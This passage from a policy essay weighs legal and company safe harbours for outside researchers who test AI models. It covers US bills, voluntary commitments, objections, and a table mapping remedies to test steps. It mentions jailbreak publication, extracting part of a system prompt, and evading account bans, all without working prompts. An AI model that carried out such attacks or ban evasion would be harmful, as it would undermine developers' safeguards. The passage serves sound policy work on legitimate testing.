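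*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protection against both lawsuits and account suspension for researchers who disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. It points out that companies can use their websites to give permission to test and promise not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation. The EU's Code of Practice already contains such a promise, though probably only for evaluators the company selects.

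### The bills in Congress and the White House accord

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most powerful AI models, none of which had become law. The proposals would bring more outsiders into AI companies, but as appointed evaluators.

*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of Lori Trahan's bill, which would require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit and publish a redacted report. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

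The summary mentions no protection for unappointed researchers. A verifier could subcontract specialised work, perhaps to a university, but the subject would be limited to catastrophes, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A study of hiring bias is far outside that definition.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with the other two proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it also relies on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

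Their comparison mentions no defence for uninvited testers in any of the three. Neither does the SAFE AI Act sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Both summaries could have left out a short clause that provides one. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors still wanted comments, so researchers have a chance to ask for such a defence.

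None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. That is a change from the July FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding their own duties on third-party auditing. California could therefore void contract terms that forbid good-faith testing. This would matter a great deal because Californian law probably governs most of these contracts. But California couldn't remove a company's federal claims under section 1201 or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. So far, its plans also favour appointed outsiders, as *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state's November proposals included independent monitors for AI labs.

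The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, takes the same approach. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor hired by OpenAI has OpenAI's permission, so the commitment does not protect a team testing through an ordinary account.

An earlier set of White House commitments was closer to what testers want. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, Klyman and colleagues called the results uneven, because some companies rewarded people who found security flaws but few protected safety research. Klyman and colleagues want policymakers to require safe harbours if companies won't adopt them.

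### Objections to a safe harbour

**Attackers could pose as researchers.** Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, so anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses it, even if they call themselves a researcher. For the legal promise, this is a good answer, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter criminals who hide their identity anyway.

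That answer is weaker for the technical promise not to suspend a researcher's account. Such an account would be valuable to an attacker, and Anthropic says that fraudsters already exploit its routes for researchers. If a false researcher obtains instructions for a biological weapon, closing the account afterwards doesn't recover them. Advance review seems justified for tests that could produce such instructions, while a right of appeal should be enough for a bias audit.

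Protection for good-faith research depends on who decides what good faith means. If the company decides alone, it can withhold protection from anyone who embarrasses it. HackerOne wants the company and the researcher to agree, and to consult best practices and standards if they can't. But it names no arbitrator, so the company could still refuse protection. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers might have to justify their conduct in court, which is independent but costs far more than most testers can afford. An outside panel would be cheaper, and it could also be independent if the company didn't choose all its members.

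**Publishing a jailbreak can help others use it.** A safe harbour reduces this risk by requiring researchers to report to the developer first, but the developer may still not know how to stop the jailbreak after 90 days. The researcher could then publish the failure rate without the working prompt, so the public would still learn that the safeguard fails.

But a company shouldn't be able to postpone a paper indefinitely by saying it is still working on a repair. A fixed deadline prevents this, with extensions only for the most dangerous details.

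**A company can withdraw its promise** overnight by rewriting a web page, whereas a statute lasts until the legislature repeals it. HackerOne bans retroactive withdrawal, which protects completed research. It also makes withdrawal a little harder, since a company that has switched on the AI safe harbour has to ask HackerOne to switch it off. Neither rule helps a team that has sent only half the prompts for a two-year study. A researcher could save a dated copy of the promise, and a court might hold the company to it for work already done, but that would not guarantee future access.

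A company also can't waive other people's rights. If a model reproduces a frame from a film, its developer can promise not to sue the tester who prints it, but the studio can still sue.

### Which steps each remedy would protect

The four main remedies would help the university team at different points. In the table, the company promise is assumed to include both parts of the 2024 proposal, and the statutory defence is assumed to cover computer misuse, section 1201 and trade secret claims. A ban on contract override would work like the EU rule that voids terms against observing and testing software, but it would clearly cover hosted models.

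| Step | Company promise | Statutory defence | Ban on contract override | Duty to grant access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accepting the terms | Waives the restriction for research | No effect on the contract | Voids the restriction | Helps only if the duty overrides the terms |
| 2. Sending 20,000 prompts | Protected | Protected from the listed claims | Protected from a contract claim | Protected for eligible researchers |
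| 3. Obtaining part of the system prompt | Probably protected if the company's rules include it | Protected | Contract claim only | Only if the duty includes the prompt |
| 4. Account closure | Appeal and reinstatement | No help | Little help | Strong protection |
| 5. Using a colleague's account | Not protected | Probably not protected | Not protected | Not protected, but access makes it unnecessary |
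| 6. Publishing the results | Protected after the agreed delay | Only if it covers disclosure | Voids a ban on publishing | Needs a separate right to publish |

A company promise covers the most steps but is the easiest to withdraw. A statutory defence is more durable and would remove the most serious threats, including prosecution. A ban on contract override would correct the result in *Bowers* and *Davidson*, where US courts enforced standard terms against reverse engineering. Under either law, the developer could still close the tester's account.

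Only a duty to grant access deals fully with step 4. It would probably be the hardest protection to enact, because it takes away the developer's right to choose its users. Legislators could limit the intrusion by applying the duty only to products already on sale to the public. They could also make safe harbours compulsory, as Klyman and colleagues suggest, which would make the company's promise legally binding without requiring it to accept every applicant.

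Step 5 is the only part of the example that no remedy clearly covers. That gap is justified because a developer couldn't keep out real attackers if banned users could move to someone else's account. A fast appeal would serve the team better than permission to evade the ban.

Any rule requiring access would also have to specify who pays for it. The team's 20,000 prompts use computing power, and a developer could fairly object to supplying it free to everyone who asks. That objection wouldn't apply if the team paid the ordinary API price, but researchers without a grant would then need free credit, ideally from a fund the developer doesn't control.
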